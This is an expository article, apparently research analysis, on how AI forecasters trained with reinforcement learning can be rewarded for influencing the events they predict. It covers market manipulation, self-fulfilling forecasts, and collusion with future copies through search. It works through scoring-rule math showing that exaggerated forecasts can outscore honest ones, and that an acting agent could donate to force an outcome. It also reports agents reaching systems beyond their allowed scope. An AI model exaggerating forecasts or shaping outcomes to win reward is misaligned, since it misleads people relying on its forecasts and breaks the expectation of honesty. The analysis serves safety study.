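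Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, measured how long such a push lasts. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet mostly for reputation and for winnings they can give to charity. In each market, they randomly chose whether to bet enough to raise the price by five percentage points, bet enough to lower it by five, or do nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the difference between the groups was still visible after 60 days. A second experiment, with a currency that users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results.

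Earlier research had suggested that the effects of manipulation would fade quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi cite a 1998 experiment in which Colin Camerer placed large bets on horse races and cancelled them shortly before the start. The bets' effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the effects of their own bets lasted because the resulting prices still looked plausible, and that a much larger push might have persuaded fewer people.

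The cost of a push depends on the market's liquidity. On Manifold, a program takes the other side of every bet from a reserve of "yes" and "no" shares. If it holds *y* yes shares and *n* no shares, the price of a yes share is

price = *n* / (*n* + *y*)

After each bet, the program sets its reserves so that *n* × *y* stays the same. If someone spends *x* on yes shares, the no reserve grows to *n* + *x* and the yes reserve shrinks to *ny* / (*n* + *x*). With 1,000 shares of each kind, the price starts at 50%, and a bet of about 106 raises it to 55%. With 10,000 of each, the same change costs about 1,060.

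Suppose a model forecasts 60% when the market price is 50%, and its penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the later price. If the price stays at 50%, the penalty is 0.01. If someone pushes the price to 55% and it stays there, the penalty falls to 0.0025, even though the event is no more likely.

Rasooly and Rozzi found that a market was harder to manipulate if it had more traders, more activity or a duplicate on another site. Levy chose the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, so this would give some protection even if the training had used later prices.

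### Forecasts that come back through search

Han and colleagues let their FutureWorld agents read Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and Manifold while searching, and they note that other forecasting systems generally allow this too. AI systems now post forecasts and trade on some of these sites, so a model searching for outside opinion could find a number that another copy of the same model put there. If it treats this number as independent evidence, the copies will become more confident without any new information.

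Market prices can also occasionally turn up in searches that don't ask for them. Levy had an AI search service write 1,024 summaries of news relevant to the questions, without requesting prices. One summary contained the exact current market price, seven contained figures close to it, and ten contained older prices that had since changed a good deal.

Copies that agree with one another do not change tomorrow's weather, and a reward based on the actual outcome will penalise any mistake they share. The problem is greater when the label is itself a forecast, as in the method Arun proposes for questions that take a long time to resolve. For example, a model asked in August about a November election predicts the forecast it will give in September, rather than the winner. In September, it predicts its October forecast. Each answer is rewarded for matching the next one, and only the October forecast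 is compared with the election result.

Arun considers that last comparison essential, because without it the model could give any answer as long as its later answers agreed with it. Arun also mentions the risk that the model will collude with its future copies, but is unsure how serious this is. Search would make collusion easier, since the September copy could look up the August forecast and repeat it.

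### Changing the record

A forecast can also be rewarded for an event that never happened, if it influences whoever decides how the question resolves. There is little opportunity for this in FutureWorld. For each source of questions, its software has a program that looks up the result in the source's own data, such as a published temperature or commodity price, so a forecast could change the recorded result only by changing that data.

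If a language model judges from news articles whether an event occurred, published forecasts could mislead it. When the questions are about past events, the judge can use articles published before the forecaster was trained. In live training, where the questions are about future events, the articles might report the forecaster's own published predictions. If a headline reports that an AI system predicts a ceasefire will collapse, an unreliable judge could mistake it for evidence that the ceasefire has collapsed.

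One of Levy's examples shows how such a mistake can happen without any manipulation. A Polymarket question asked whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would be broken by 11 July 2025. The rules required a strike that hit the other country's territory, and intercepted missiles did not count. Three months after the deadline, the AI search service generated a summary stating that the two sides had broken the ceasefire within hours and that the market would have resolved "yes". Levy says the summary was wrong. The market price was 0.6%, but the forecasting model relied on the summary and answered 100%. The summary was only background for a forecast, but a judge that made the same error would have recorded a false outcome and rewarded the forecasts that agreed with it.

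### Acting through tools

A search tool gives an agent little power over events. FutureWorld has 500 questions a day, with four attempts at each and at least one search per attempt, so it generates at least 2,000 searches a day. These could change the answer to a question about search traffic, such as how many people looked up an obscure subject yesterday, but they would not affect almost any other question.

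An agent that can send email, post on social media or spend money has many more ways to change the outcome. It could publish its forecast, contact the people involved, or do the thing it predicted. Arun warns that self-fulfilling forecasts may become much harder to deal with if the AI also acts in the world between forecasts. Arun suggests using the system only for forecasting, which would make it much less useful.

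Prediction Arena limited its agents to a fixed list of tools for trading, searching and taking notes, and its software rejected any attempt to use another. Such a limit works only if the software enforces it reliably. In 2026, several AI agents under test accessed external systems that their developers had not meant them to use.

### Outcomes that are cheap to change

How much an agent could influence an outcome with its tools, or a forecast through its readers, also depends on how hard that outcome is to change. A question in FutureWorld's daily benchmark asks which of 22 words and phrases Google will say on its next earnings call, where it discusses its results with investors. The options include "Banana", "TikTok" and "Dividend". Whoever is speaking on the call can settle any of these by saying it. Kalshi and Polymarket take bets on such questions in what they call mention markets, and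 Prediction Arena's list of markets included two series on what Donald Trump would say.

On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, deliberately settled a prediction market on which words speakers would use during the company's earnings call. People had bet about $84,000 on it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), he ended the call by reading out a list: "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". DL News reports that he said on the call that he had been a little distracted because he was following the market.

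The chief executive acted on the list of words alone, without an AI forecast. But the same thing could happen if a forecast gave "Web3" a 90% chance of being said and reached the person about to speak. That person could decide the outcome by saying the word or leaving it out, and might well have bet on it.

FutureWorld used the Google question to test its models, not to train them. But none of its filters for training questions checks whether one person could easily decide the outcome, so the training set could include some questions of this kind.

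### Which routes are open in which set-up?

In the table, "closed" means a forecast cannot affect its own reward by that route. "Side effects" means it can do so only by accident, through the traces that ordinary searches leave.

| Route | Resolved questions | Live, unread forecasts | Live, published forecasts | Live, acting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read the forecast and act on it | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
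| The agent trades | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |
| A later market price is the label | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| Other copies find the forecast through search | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| The forecast sways the judge | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| The agent affects the event with its tools | Closed | Side effects | Side effects | Open |

Every entry in the first column is closed because the events are over. The second column depends on nobody publishing the stored forecasts early and on the judge not seeing them. If a company trains a model on unread forecasts while selling forecasts from the same model on the same questions, its customers may learn roughly what the stored forecasts are, and the set-up is then closer to the third column.

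### One forecast and many readers

Even when a single forecast could affect the outcome, it usually has almost no influence. It has to reach someone who can affect the event, early enough to matter, and lead that person to act differently. A forecast of the temperature in Dallas can't do this because nobody who sees it can change the temperature. In sport, the players are already trying to win, so a published probability gives them little reason to play differently. An election two years away depends on millions of people, most of whom will never see the forecast and will hear a lot of other news before they vote. Arun similarly writes that it seems hard to shape the world on purpose just by answering the same forecasting question repeatedly, unless the AI's predictions have a lot of influence.

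Forecasts would have more influence if many people consulted the same model. Suppose polls put one candidate two percentage points ahead in an election with a million voters. If the polling error in that lead is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about three points, the candidate has about a 75% chance of winning. If 10,000 of the candidate's supporters read this forecast and one in a hundred of them decides not to vote as a result, the candidate loses 100 votes, and the chance of winning falls by about a tenth of a percentage point. If 300,000 supporters get the same forecast from one chatbot and respond in the same way, the candidate loses 3,000 votes, and the chance of winning falls by about three percentage points.

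The figure of one in a hundred is an assumption, and the field experiment by Gerber and colleagues suggests it may be too high. But the number of readers matters whatever the rate. If people all ask the same model, they all receive the same error and their reactions add up. The effects would partly cancel out if people used many sources, because some forecasts would be too high and others too low.

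## What does a scoring rule reward when the forecast affects the outcome?

If a forecast can move an event's probability by even a few percentage points, the honest forecast may no longer earn the best score. Oesterheld and colleagues explain why using a function *f*, where *f*(*p*) is the event's probability after the forecaster announces *p*. The forecaster's expected score is *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*)), the average score for announcing *p* when the event happens with probability *f*(*p*).

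For the Brier score, the expected loss is still the sum of two terms, with *f*(*p*) in place of a fixed belief:

*L*(*p*) = (*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*))

The first term is the penalty for inaccuracy, and the second is the penalty for the event's uncertainty. When the forecast affects the outcome, it changes both terms, so a forecaster can improve their expected score by giving a less accurate forecast that makes the outcome more certain.

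In this notation, a fixed point is a forecast for which *f*(*p*) = *p*. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because the forecaster still believes the forecast after announcing it. The performative optimum is the forecast with the best expected score, taking into account its effect on the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues had pointed out in *Performative Prediction* (2020) that the corresponding properties of whole models, which they call stability and optimality, generally differ.

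### An 80% chance announced as 90%

Suppose the event is that a crowdfunding campaign reaches its target, and that people are readier to give to a campaign they expect to succeed. Let

*f*(*p*) = 0.64 + 0.2*p*

so that every ten points on the forecast add two points to the campaign's chances. The only fixed point is 0.80, because 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.80. The table compares it with other announcements.

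| Announced | Resulting probability | Cost of inaccuracy | Cost of uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.0064 | 0.1716 | 0.1780 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.0016 | 0.1539 | 0.1555 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.0064 | 0.1476 | 0.1540 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.0144 | 0.1411 | 0.1555 |
| 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.0256 | 0.1344 | 0.1600 |

The forecaster scores best by announcing 0.90, despite knowing that the probability will then be 0.82. Even announcing that success is certain scores as well as the honest forecast of 0.80.

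The derivative of the loss explains why honesty is not the best policy:

*L*′(*p*) = 2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) − *f*′(*p*)(2*p* − 1)

At the fixed point the first part is zero, which leaves −0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12. The slope is negative, so the loss falls if the forecaster announces slightly more than 0.80. Because errors are squared, small ones add very little to the loss. Raising the announcement from 0.80 to 0.81 adds only 0.00006 to the inaccuracy term, while it takes 0.0012 off the uncertainty term. Each further point of exaggeration increases the inaccuracy term by more than the last. In this example the derivative simplifies to 1.2*p* − 1.08, which reaches zero at 0.90.

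The announcement of 0.90 has two faults. First, it is wrong by 8 points, which can hurt anyone who relies on it. Someone who trusts it and pays 88 cents for a contract worth $1 if the campaign succeeds expects to make 2 cents, but on average loses 6. Second, it makes the campaign 2 points more likely to succeed than the honest forecast would, and the forecaster's only reason for doing this is the score.

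Only the first fault would show up in the forecaster's record. If the forecaster announced 90% for many such campaigns, about 82% of them would succeed, and a calibration check would show that it was overconfident. The check would not show why, since bad training can also make a forecaster overconfident. It also would not show that some of those campaigns succeeded because of the forecast.

### How the exaggeration depends on the influence

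Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a formula that covers this example and many others. In Chan's "drift" model, an event has a probability *b* before the forecast, and the announcement pulls it part of the way towards itself:

*f*(*p*) = α*p* + (1 − α)*b*

The number α measures the forecaster's influence, from 0 for none to 1 for an event that simply takes on the announced probability. If α is below a half, the announcement with the best Brier score is

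*b* + α(2*b* − 1) / (2 − 4α)

or the nearest possible probability if this falls below 0 or above 1. The crowdfunding example has *b* = 0.8 and α = 0.2, and the formula gives 0.8 + 0.12 / 1.2 = 0.90. The forecaster exaggerates upwards when the event is more likely than not and downwards when it is less likely, so it would announce a 20% chance as 10%. With this amount of influence, it would announce anything with an honest probability of 87.5% or more as certain.

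| Influence α | Best announcement when *b* = 0.8 | Resulting probability | Error | Loss saved compared with honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.803 | 0.800 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 0.838 | 0.804 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.080 | 0.006 |
| 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.120 | 0.040 |
| 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.040 | 0.120 |

When influence is weak, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the influence, but the gain from exaggerating shrinks with its square. At α = 0.01 that gain is about a hundred-thousandth of a point. Chance affects the score on a single question far more, since a forecast of 0.8 loses 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

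At the other end of the table, where the forecaster has great influence, the error falls again while the saving keeps growing. Such a forecaster can predict an outcome with certainty and be close to right, because the prediction itself makes the outcome nearly certain. Its forecasts would look more accurate than those of a forecaster with moderate influence, even though it had changed the outcomes far more.

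Chan also asks whether fines would keep the forecaster honest. Someone may audit the forecaster, and the expected fine grows with the square of the distance between the announcement and *b*. A large enough fine brings the best announcement arbitrarily close to *b*. But under a strictly proper scoring rule, no fine makes the two equal unless *b* is exactly 0, a half or 1. Because the distance is squared, a very small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the expected fine. Chan concedes that it is unclear how anyone would impose such a fine on an algorithm, and that the auditor would need some knowledge of the true probability.

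### Forecasts that work against themselves

A confident election forecast may keep the leader's supporters at home. Chan models this with "reversion", in which extreme announcements pull the probability back towards a half:

*f*(*p*) = 0.5*w* + (1 − *w*)*b*, where *w* = 4(*p* − 0.5)²

If a candidate has an 80% chance before any forecast, announcing 80% reduces it to about 69%. The fixed point, where the announced chance matches the resulting one, is about 73.4%. A forecaster with the best expected Brier score would instead announce 68.1%, and the candidate's chance would then be 76.0%. This forecast understates the candidate's chance, so fewer supporters stay at home and the result is easier to predict. The expected loss is 0.188, compared with 0.195 at the fixed point.

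Chan counts a report as honest if it equals *b*, the probability before the forecast. In the drift model *b* is also the fixed point, but here *b* is 80% and the fixed point is 73.4%, and the best-scoring announcement differs from both. A reader deciding whether to vote might want to know *b*, while a reader placing a bet needs the fixed point.

Sometimes no fixed point exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes policymakers who impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak above one half. In the paper's simplified version, distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens. Any forecast above one half is then wrong because the outbreak doesn't happen, and any other forecast is wrong because it does.

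A Brier score still ranks wrong forecasts against each other. If the forecaster announces 50%, the policymakers do nothing, the outbreak happens, and the loss is 0.25. If the forecaster announces 51%, the policymakers prevent the outbreak, and the loss is 0.2601. The forecast that lets the outbreak happen therefore gets a slightly better score. The difference is tiny and comes from where the policymakers set their threshold, but the score doesn't offset it by counting the people who fall ill.

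Such cases require a jump in people's reaction, which Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani assumed would not happen. If *f* has no jumps and its slope always stays between −1 and 1 by some margin, there is exactly one fixed point.

### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Even a forecaster that had to choose a fixed point might have several to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

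*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

This function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Between 0.6 and 0.9, alarm causes more alarm, so announcing 70% leads to a probability of 71.8%. Between 0.1 and 0.6, the forecast reassures more people than it frightens, so announcing 50% leads to a probability of 47.6%.

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected Brier loss |
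|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

At a fixed point, where the forecast *p* matches the probability of the event once the forecast is made, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster therefore avoids 60% and is indifferent between 10% and 90%. Both of those forecasts are honest, but the bank will probably survive after one and probably fail after the other.

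If the forecaster may announce any number, the best is 100%, which makes the probability of a run 94.6% and the expected loss 0.054. The best reassuring forecast is about 3%, with an expected loss of 0.078. Predicting a run scores better only because, with this particular *f*, the outcome is closer to certain after a high forecast than after a low one. With a different reaction from depositors, the same scoring rule would favour calming them down. The logarithmic score gives much the same result, with a best announcement of about 97% and a resulting chance of a run of about 94%.

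Other strictly proper rules also give the best score to an extreme fixed point, because the expected score for an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the probability (its graph curves upwards). A fixed point between two others can therefore never have the best score of the three. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that on a yes/no question, the best-scoring fixed point is always either the lowest or the highest.

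Which outcome scores better depends on the rule, and some rules favour one outcome directly. The reward that Chandak and colleagues used, for example, averages *p* + *p*² for an honest answer with probability *p* of being correct. It was harmless on past events, but suppose someone used it on a live question about which bank would fail next, and published the answers. Naming a bank with a 20% chance of being next would give the model an average reward of 0.24. If being named raised that chance to 60%, and the model reported 60%, the average would be 0.96. The reward's extra point for a correct answer increases the incentive to make the answer correct.

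Boeken and colleagues note that a correct forecast need not lead to a desirable outcome. The forecaster's record also cannot show whether a different forecast would have led to a better one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable if the data it produces cannot show that it is suboptimal. If a forecaster announced a 90% chance of a run at each of a thousand banks like the one in the example, about 900 would suffer one, and the forecaster would be perfectly calibrated. Finding out that about 800 of those runs were avoidable would require knowing what would have happened after a forecast of 10%.

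### How often is the honest forecast also the best one?

These examples could be unusual, so Oesterheld and colleagues looked for general results. They first proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction *f* whose only fixed point is that probability, but under which a different announcement scores better. The proof uses a reaction that makes almost any forecast come nearly true. For instance, if *f*(*p*) = 0.06 + 0.9*p*, the only honest answer is 60%, with a Brier loss of 0.24. Announcing 100% leads to a probability of 96% and a loss of only 0.04.

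Their next result is that such cases are the norm. For a yes/no question, let *G*(*p*) be the expected score for an honest forecast of *p*, and let *g*(*p*) be its slope. The expected score of any announcement then changes at the rate

*g*′(*p*)(*f*(*p*) − *p*) + *f*′(*p*)*g*(*p*)

At the best announcement between 0 and 1, this rate must be zero. The first part vanishes at a fixed point, so the second part must vanish too, which requires *f*′(*p*) = 0 or *g*(*p*) = 0. Either people's reaction must be flat at exactly that forecast, or the fixed point must lie exactly where the score for honesty is at its lowest, which for the Brier score is 50%. If nature draws *f* at random from a broad family of smooth functions, either coincidence has probability zero:

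Pr(some *p* strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and a performative optimum) = 0

The result shows only that the two forecasts differ, and the difference may be far too small to matter. It also assumes that *f* is random and varies with the forecast. When a model trains on resolved questions, or on live questions where nobody reads its forecasts, the forecast can't affect the outcome, so *f*′ is zero everywhere and the honest forecast still has the best expected score.

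Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result. They consider forecasts that are conditional on something, such as a policy decision, and that affect the outcome only through it. A correct forecast then always exists, but the usual proper scoring rules do not, in general, make it the best one to report.

### Limits on the error

For the Brier score, setting the derivative *L*′(*p*) to zero gives the size of the error directly:

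*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*)(*p* − ½)

In the crowdfunding example this is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If the best announcement is 0 or 1, the right-hand side is still an upper limit on the size of the error. Since no forecast is more than a half away from 50%, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound for yes/no questions becomes

|*p* − *f*(*p*)| ≤ *s* × |*p* − ½| ≤ *s*/2

where *s* is the steepest slope of *f*, counting falls as well as rises. If a forecast moves the event by at most one point for every twenty points of change in the forecast, *s* is 0.05 and the error cannot exceed 2.5 points.

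The logarithmic score limits the error more tightly, to about 0.22*s*. In the crowdfunding example, the announcement with the best expected score is about 0.855, which leads to a probability of 0.811, so the error is 4.4 percentage points instead of 8. This rule also never favours announcing a certainty unless the event becomes certain, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite. Special scoring rules can reduce the error on yes/no questions further, but they have drawbacks.

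Limiting a forecast's error does not limit how far the forecast can move the event's probability. If *s* is below 1, the best announcement lies within *s*/(1 − *s*) × |*p* − ½| of the fixed point, but this limit quickly becomes too loose to be useful as *s* approaches 1. Oesterheld and colleagues plot a reaction whose only fixed point is 80% and whose slope is 0.97 for all lower forecasts. Announcing 0% instead of 80% reduces the probability from 80% to 2.4% and the Brier loss from 0.16 to 0.024, although the forecast is off by only 2.4 percentage points.

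To see how large the errors are in less carefully chosen cases, they simulated questions with five possible outcomes. They drew 1,000 random reactions, each a matrix that turns the announced probabilities into the resulting ones, and dropped 52 because the computation took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948 cases, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 away from the resulting probabilities. This distance is the square root of the summed squared errors, so 0.100 could mean that one outcome's probability was about seven points too high and another's seven points too low. In the middle half of the cases, the distance was between 0.042 and 0.138. The best-scoring forecast was farther from the fixed point, at 0.152 on average.

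Errors tended to be larger when the forecast had more influence, but the correlation was only 0.31. The error correlated more strongly (0.41) with how unequal the five probabilities were at the fixed point. This fits the yes/no formula, in which the error depends on the distance from 50% as well as on the slope. A forecaster gains little by exaggerating when the honest forecast is close to an even split.

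The average of 0.100 comes from simulations in which forecasts strongly affect outcomes. With a randomly drawn matrix, the probabilities that result from announcing that one outcome is certain are unrelated to those that result from announcing another. Few real forecasts have that much influence. The simulations suggest that large errors can occur without a specially constructed example, but they are weaker evidence of how large a deployed forecaster's errors would be.

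### What the forecaster has to know

All these results assume a forecaster that knows *f*, compares every possible announcement and picks the one with the best expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues have in mind a highly capable expert, and they assume it has definite beliefs, so its reports can be judged honest or dishonest by comparison with them. The people asking for the forecast do not know *f*, so they cannot simply correct for the exaggeration.

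*f* is hard to know. For a public election forecast, the forecaster would have to know how many people will read it and how each possible number would change their behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether such forecasts affect turnout at all. Suppose a forecaster mistook Chan's election, where extreme forecasts pull the probability back towards a half, for a case of drift with α = 0.2. It would announce 90%, the candidate's chance would fall to about 61%, and the expected loss would be 0.32, compared with 0.195 at the fixed point. A forecaster unsure of the direction of its influence may therefore do best to stay near the honest number.

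The model also covers only forecasters that affect the event through their announcements, but an agent that can take other actions has more options. If the forecaster in the crowdfunding example could also donate, it could announce that the campaign will certainly succeed and then pay whatever is missing. Its loss would be zero, and there would no longer be an error that a calibration check might catch.

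Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that, for a model in training, *f*(*p*) can also be read as the distribution that the training outcomes come from. The model doesn't have to know this distribution, and what it learns depends on the training procedure. They show that some procedures, which adjust the forecast while treating the outcome's probability as given, settle on fixed points instead of performative optima.

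## Does reinforcement learning pick up the forecast's effect on the outcome?

Whether reinforcement learning picks up the forecast's effect depends on the learning algorithm. In the crowdfunding example, announcing *p* makes the chance of success *f*(*p*) = 0.64 + 0.2*p*. An algorithm that treats each recorded outcome as a constant settles on the honest forecast of 80%. An algorithm that credits a forecast with everything that followed it, including its effect on the campaign, settles on 90%, which scores better. The two can differ in this way even if both use the Brier score and publish their forecasts.

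### Treating the outcome as a constant

In supervised learning, a program compares the forecast *p* with the recorded outcome *y* and works out how the score would have changed if *p* had been slightly different and *y* the same. For the negative Brier score, that rate of change is 2(*y* − *p*). The event happens with probability *f*(*p*), so the average push on the forecast is

2(*f*(*p*) − *p*)

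The average push is zero only at a fixed point. When a forecaster announces 90%, 82% of campaigns succeed, and the average push of −0.16 moves the forecast back towards 80%. The forecast helped produce those outcomes, but the calculation leaves out that effect. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as fixed when working out which way to adjust the model.

Treutlein and Hudson prove that several procedures of this kind lead to fixed points. In the simplest, repeated retraining, the developer publishes a forecast, records how often the event happens, and uses that frequency as the next forecast. Starting from 50%, the crowdfunding forecasts would be 74%, 78.8%, 79.8%, approaching 80%. The forecasts are certain to converge if the slope of *f* stays between −1 and 1 by some margin. If *f* slopes downward more steeply than this, each correction overshoots by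 more than the last. Learning in small steps avoids the overshooting, and it converges from nearby forecasts whenever the slope at the fixed point is below 1.

When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one training reaches. In the bank-run example, the slope is 0.4 at the 10% fixed point, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. A forecaster that starts a little below 60% therefore drifts down to 10%, and one that starts a little above drifts up to 90%, where nine in ten banks suffer a run. Treutlein and Hudson still prefer these procedures because the forecasts are honest and the training does not search for the fixed point with the best score. They add that the safest oracle would predict only things it cannot influence.

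If no fixed point exists, retraining has nowhere to settle. In the simplified Covid-19 example, the forecasts would alternate between 0% and 100%.

### Reinforcing whatever scored well

Reinforcement learning usually trains language models with a policy gradient, which makes a sampled forecast more likely the better it scored. The update doesn't calculate how a different forecast would have scored on the same outcome.

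Suppose the model forecasts 80% for some campaigns and 90% for others, and one rollout is published for each campaign. The 90% forecasts have a lower average Brier loss (0.154 versus 0.160), so training gradually makes them more common. This can happen without the developer knowing, or the model representing, why 90% scores better. The random variation between forecasts works like an experiment on the readers, and the rewards reflect how the published forecast affects the outcome.

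Treutlein and Hudson make this point in a short remark that policy gradients would again favour the performative optimum. *The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) shows the same division in ordinary performative models. It separates the effect of changing a model on fixed data from the effect of the data changing in response to the model. Repeated gradient descent follows only the first effect, and in one of the paper's examples it passes the point with the lowest loss and settles at a stable point with a higher loss. A method that follows both effects stops at the lowest-loss point, but it requires the general form of the data's response as an input. A language model's policy gradient doesn't need this, because the forecasts are themselves random samples.

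In the crowdfunding example, the accuracy effect is 2(*f*(*p*) − *p*) and the influence effect is *f*′(*p*)(2*p* − 1). The table gives the average push on the forecast from each.

| Forecast | Accuracy | Influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +0.16 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| 0.90 | −0.16 | +0.16 | 0 |
| 1.00 | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.12 |

Supervised learning uses only the accuracy column and settles at 80%, while a policy gradient with one published rollout per question uses the total and settles at 90%.

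In practice, trainers subtract a baseline from the reward, such as an estimate of the average reward for that question. If the baseline does not depend on the sampled forecast or its outcome, subtracting it reduces noise in the updates without changing the average update, so the model still settles at 90%. GRPO's baseline, the group's average reward, does not meet this condition because it depends on the same outcome as the rollout's own reward.

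### Four rollouts and one outcome

This difference hardly matters when forecasts cannot affect the event. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested methods with different baselines on simulated yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. PPO learned a separate estimate of the average reward, RLOO used the average reward of the other rollouts, and a third method was GRPO without division by the standard deviation. All three produced well-calibrated forecasts, with average calibration errors of 0.005 or less. They also performed about equally well when used to train a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the results of laboratory experiments that reduced the activity of individual genes.

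They explain GRPO's result with a short proof. For a group of *K* rollouts, subtracting the group's average multiplies the expected advantage by 1 − 1/*K* without changing its direction. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to questions with more than two answers and states the assumption it needs, that the forecasts are independent of the shared outcome given the question and the evidence. Publishing one of the rollouts before the event breaks this assumption.

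Neither paper covers that case, and no published analysis of it seems to exist. The result here is therefore a new calculation with no experimental support.

Suppose the model makes *K* forecasts of the same campaign, and the developer publishes one of them at random. Let *q* be the campaign's chance of success after publication. A rollout that forecasts *pᵢ* has an expected Brier loss of

(*pᵢ* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

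The second term, the cost of the event's own uncertainty, is the same for every rollout in the group. It therefore cancels when GRPO subtracts the average. If the other rollouts all forecast *m*, the expected advantage of a rollout that forecasts *p* is

(1 − 1/*K*) × [(*m* − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)²]

When *p* equals *m*, the bracket is zero whatever *q* is. A rollout therefore gains nothing by shifting the event if its forecast is the same as everyone else's, and for small differences between forecasts only accuracy matters. The average push on a narrow cluster of forecasts around *m* is

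−2(1 − 1/*K*)(*m* − *f*(*m*))

With four rollouts near 90%, this is −2 × 0.75 × (0.90 − 0.82) = −0.12, which moves the model back towards 80%. This push is three quarters of the accuracy column in the table and includes nothing from the influence column. When the reaction is a straight line, as it is here, the same formula gives the push on the average forecast even if the forecasts are far apart, provided they are spread evenly on both sides of the average.

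Announcing 90% improves the published rollout's score, but it improves the others' scores more. If one rollout announces 90% while the other three forecast 80%, the chance of success rises to 82%. The published rollout's expected loss falls from 0.160 to 0.154, while the others' losses fall to 0.148 because they benefit from the more predictable outcome without having exaggerated. The published rollout therefore scores below the group's average, so training discourages its forecast.

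Hudson's zero-sum scoring, which subtracts the average score of rival forecasters, works in a similar way, though Hudson's proofs cover competing forecasters who know the true probabilities, not GRPO. Treutlein and Hudson had earlier written, about a model of prediction-market traders, that subtracting another trader's score "does not matter for the game". That is true if a trader's report has no effect on the event. Otherwise, the report also changes the other trader's score, so subtracting that score removes part of the incentive to influence the event.

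### Where the cancellation stops working

The calculation above applies when the forecasts differ only slightly. When they differ more, a published rollout can gain an advantage by moving the event's probability towards its own forecast and away from the others. The table shows a case where one rollout publishes 90% and three others forecast 80%. It compares reactions of different strengths, all with a fixed point at 80%.

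| Slope of *f* | Chance after announcing 0.90 | Expected loss of the published rollout | Expected loss of the others | Published rollout's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.154 | 0.148 | −0.0045 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.106 | 0.112 | +0.0045 |

If the published rollout moves its forecast a distance *d* from the fixed point, where the slope is *s*, its advantage is (1 − 1/*K*)(2*s* − 1)*d*². This advantage is positive when *s* is above one half, because the event's probability then ends up closer to the published forecast than to the other rollouts' forecasts.

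This is harder to exploit when the developer publishes one of the rollouts at random. With a slope of 0.8 and four rollouts, a forecast of 90% has an advantage of 0.0045 when the developer publishes it and −0.0075 when the developer publishes one of the others, which happens three times as often. Its average advantage is −0.0045. A forecast away from the fixed point has a positive average advantage only if the slope exceeds *K*/2, where *K* is the number of rollouts, so the threshold is 2 for a group of four. At slopes that high, the fixed point is already unstable, because learning in small steps moves away from it once the slope exceeds 1.

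But the threshold of one half applies if the model can tell which rollout the developer will publish, for instance because only that rollout's prompt mentions a client. The model could then learn to exaggerate published forecasts and give honest ones otherwise.

An agent that can act has a more direct way to beat the rest of its group. Suppose each of the four rollouts can donate to the campaign. Three forecast 80% and donate nothing. The fourth forecasts 100% and donates whatever is missing, so the campaign succeeds. The fourth has a loss of zero, the others have a loss of 0.04 each, and the fourth's advantage is +0.03. It gets this advantage every time, because the donation takes effect whatever the developer publishes. The forecast and the chance of success both rose by 20 points, which is a slope of 1 in the terms used above. Subtracting the group's average therefore gives little protection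 in live training of an agent that can act.

The cancellation also requires every rollout in the group to share one outcome. A developer who wanted faster feedback might replace the real public with simulated readers and give each rollout its own simulated campaign. Each forecast would then affect only its own reward. The group's average would still reduce noise, but it would no longer cancel any of the influence column, and the model would settle at 90%.

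### Changing the baseline

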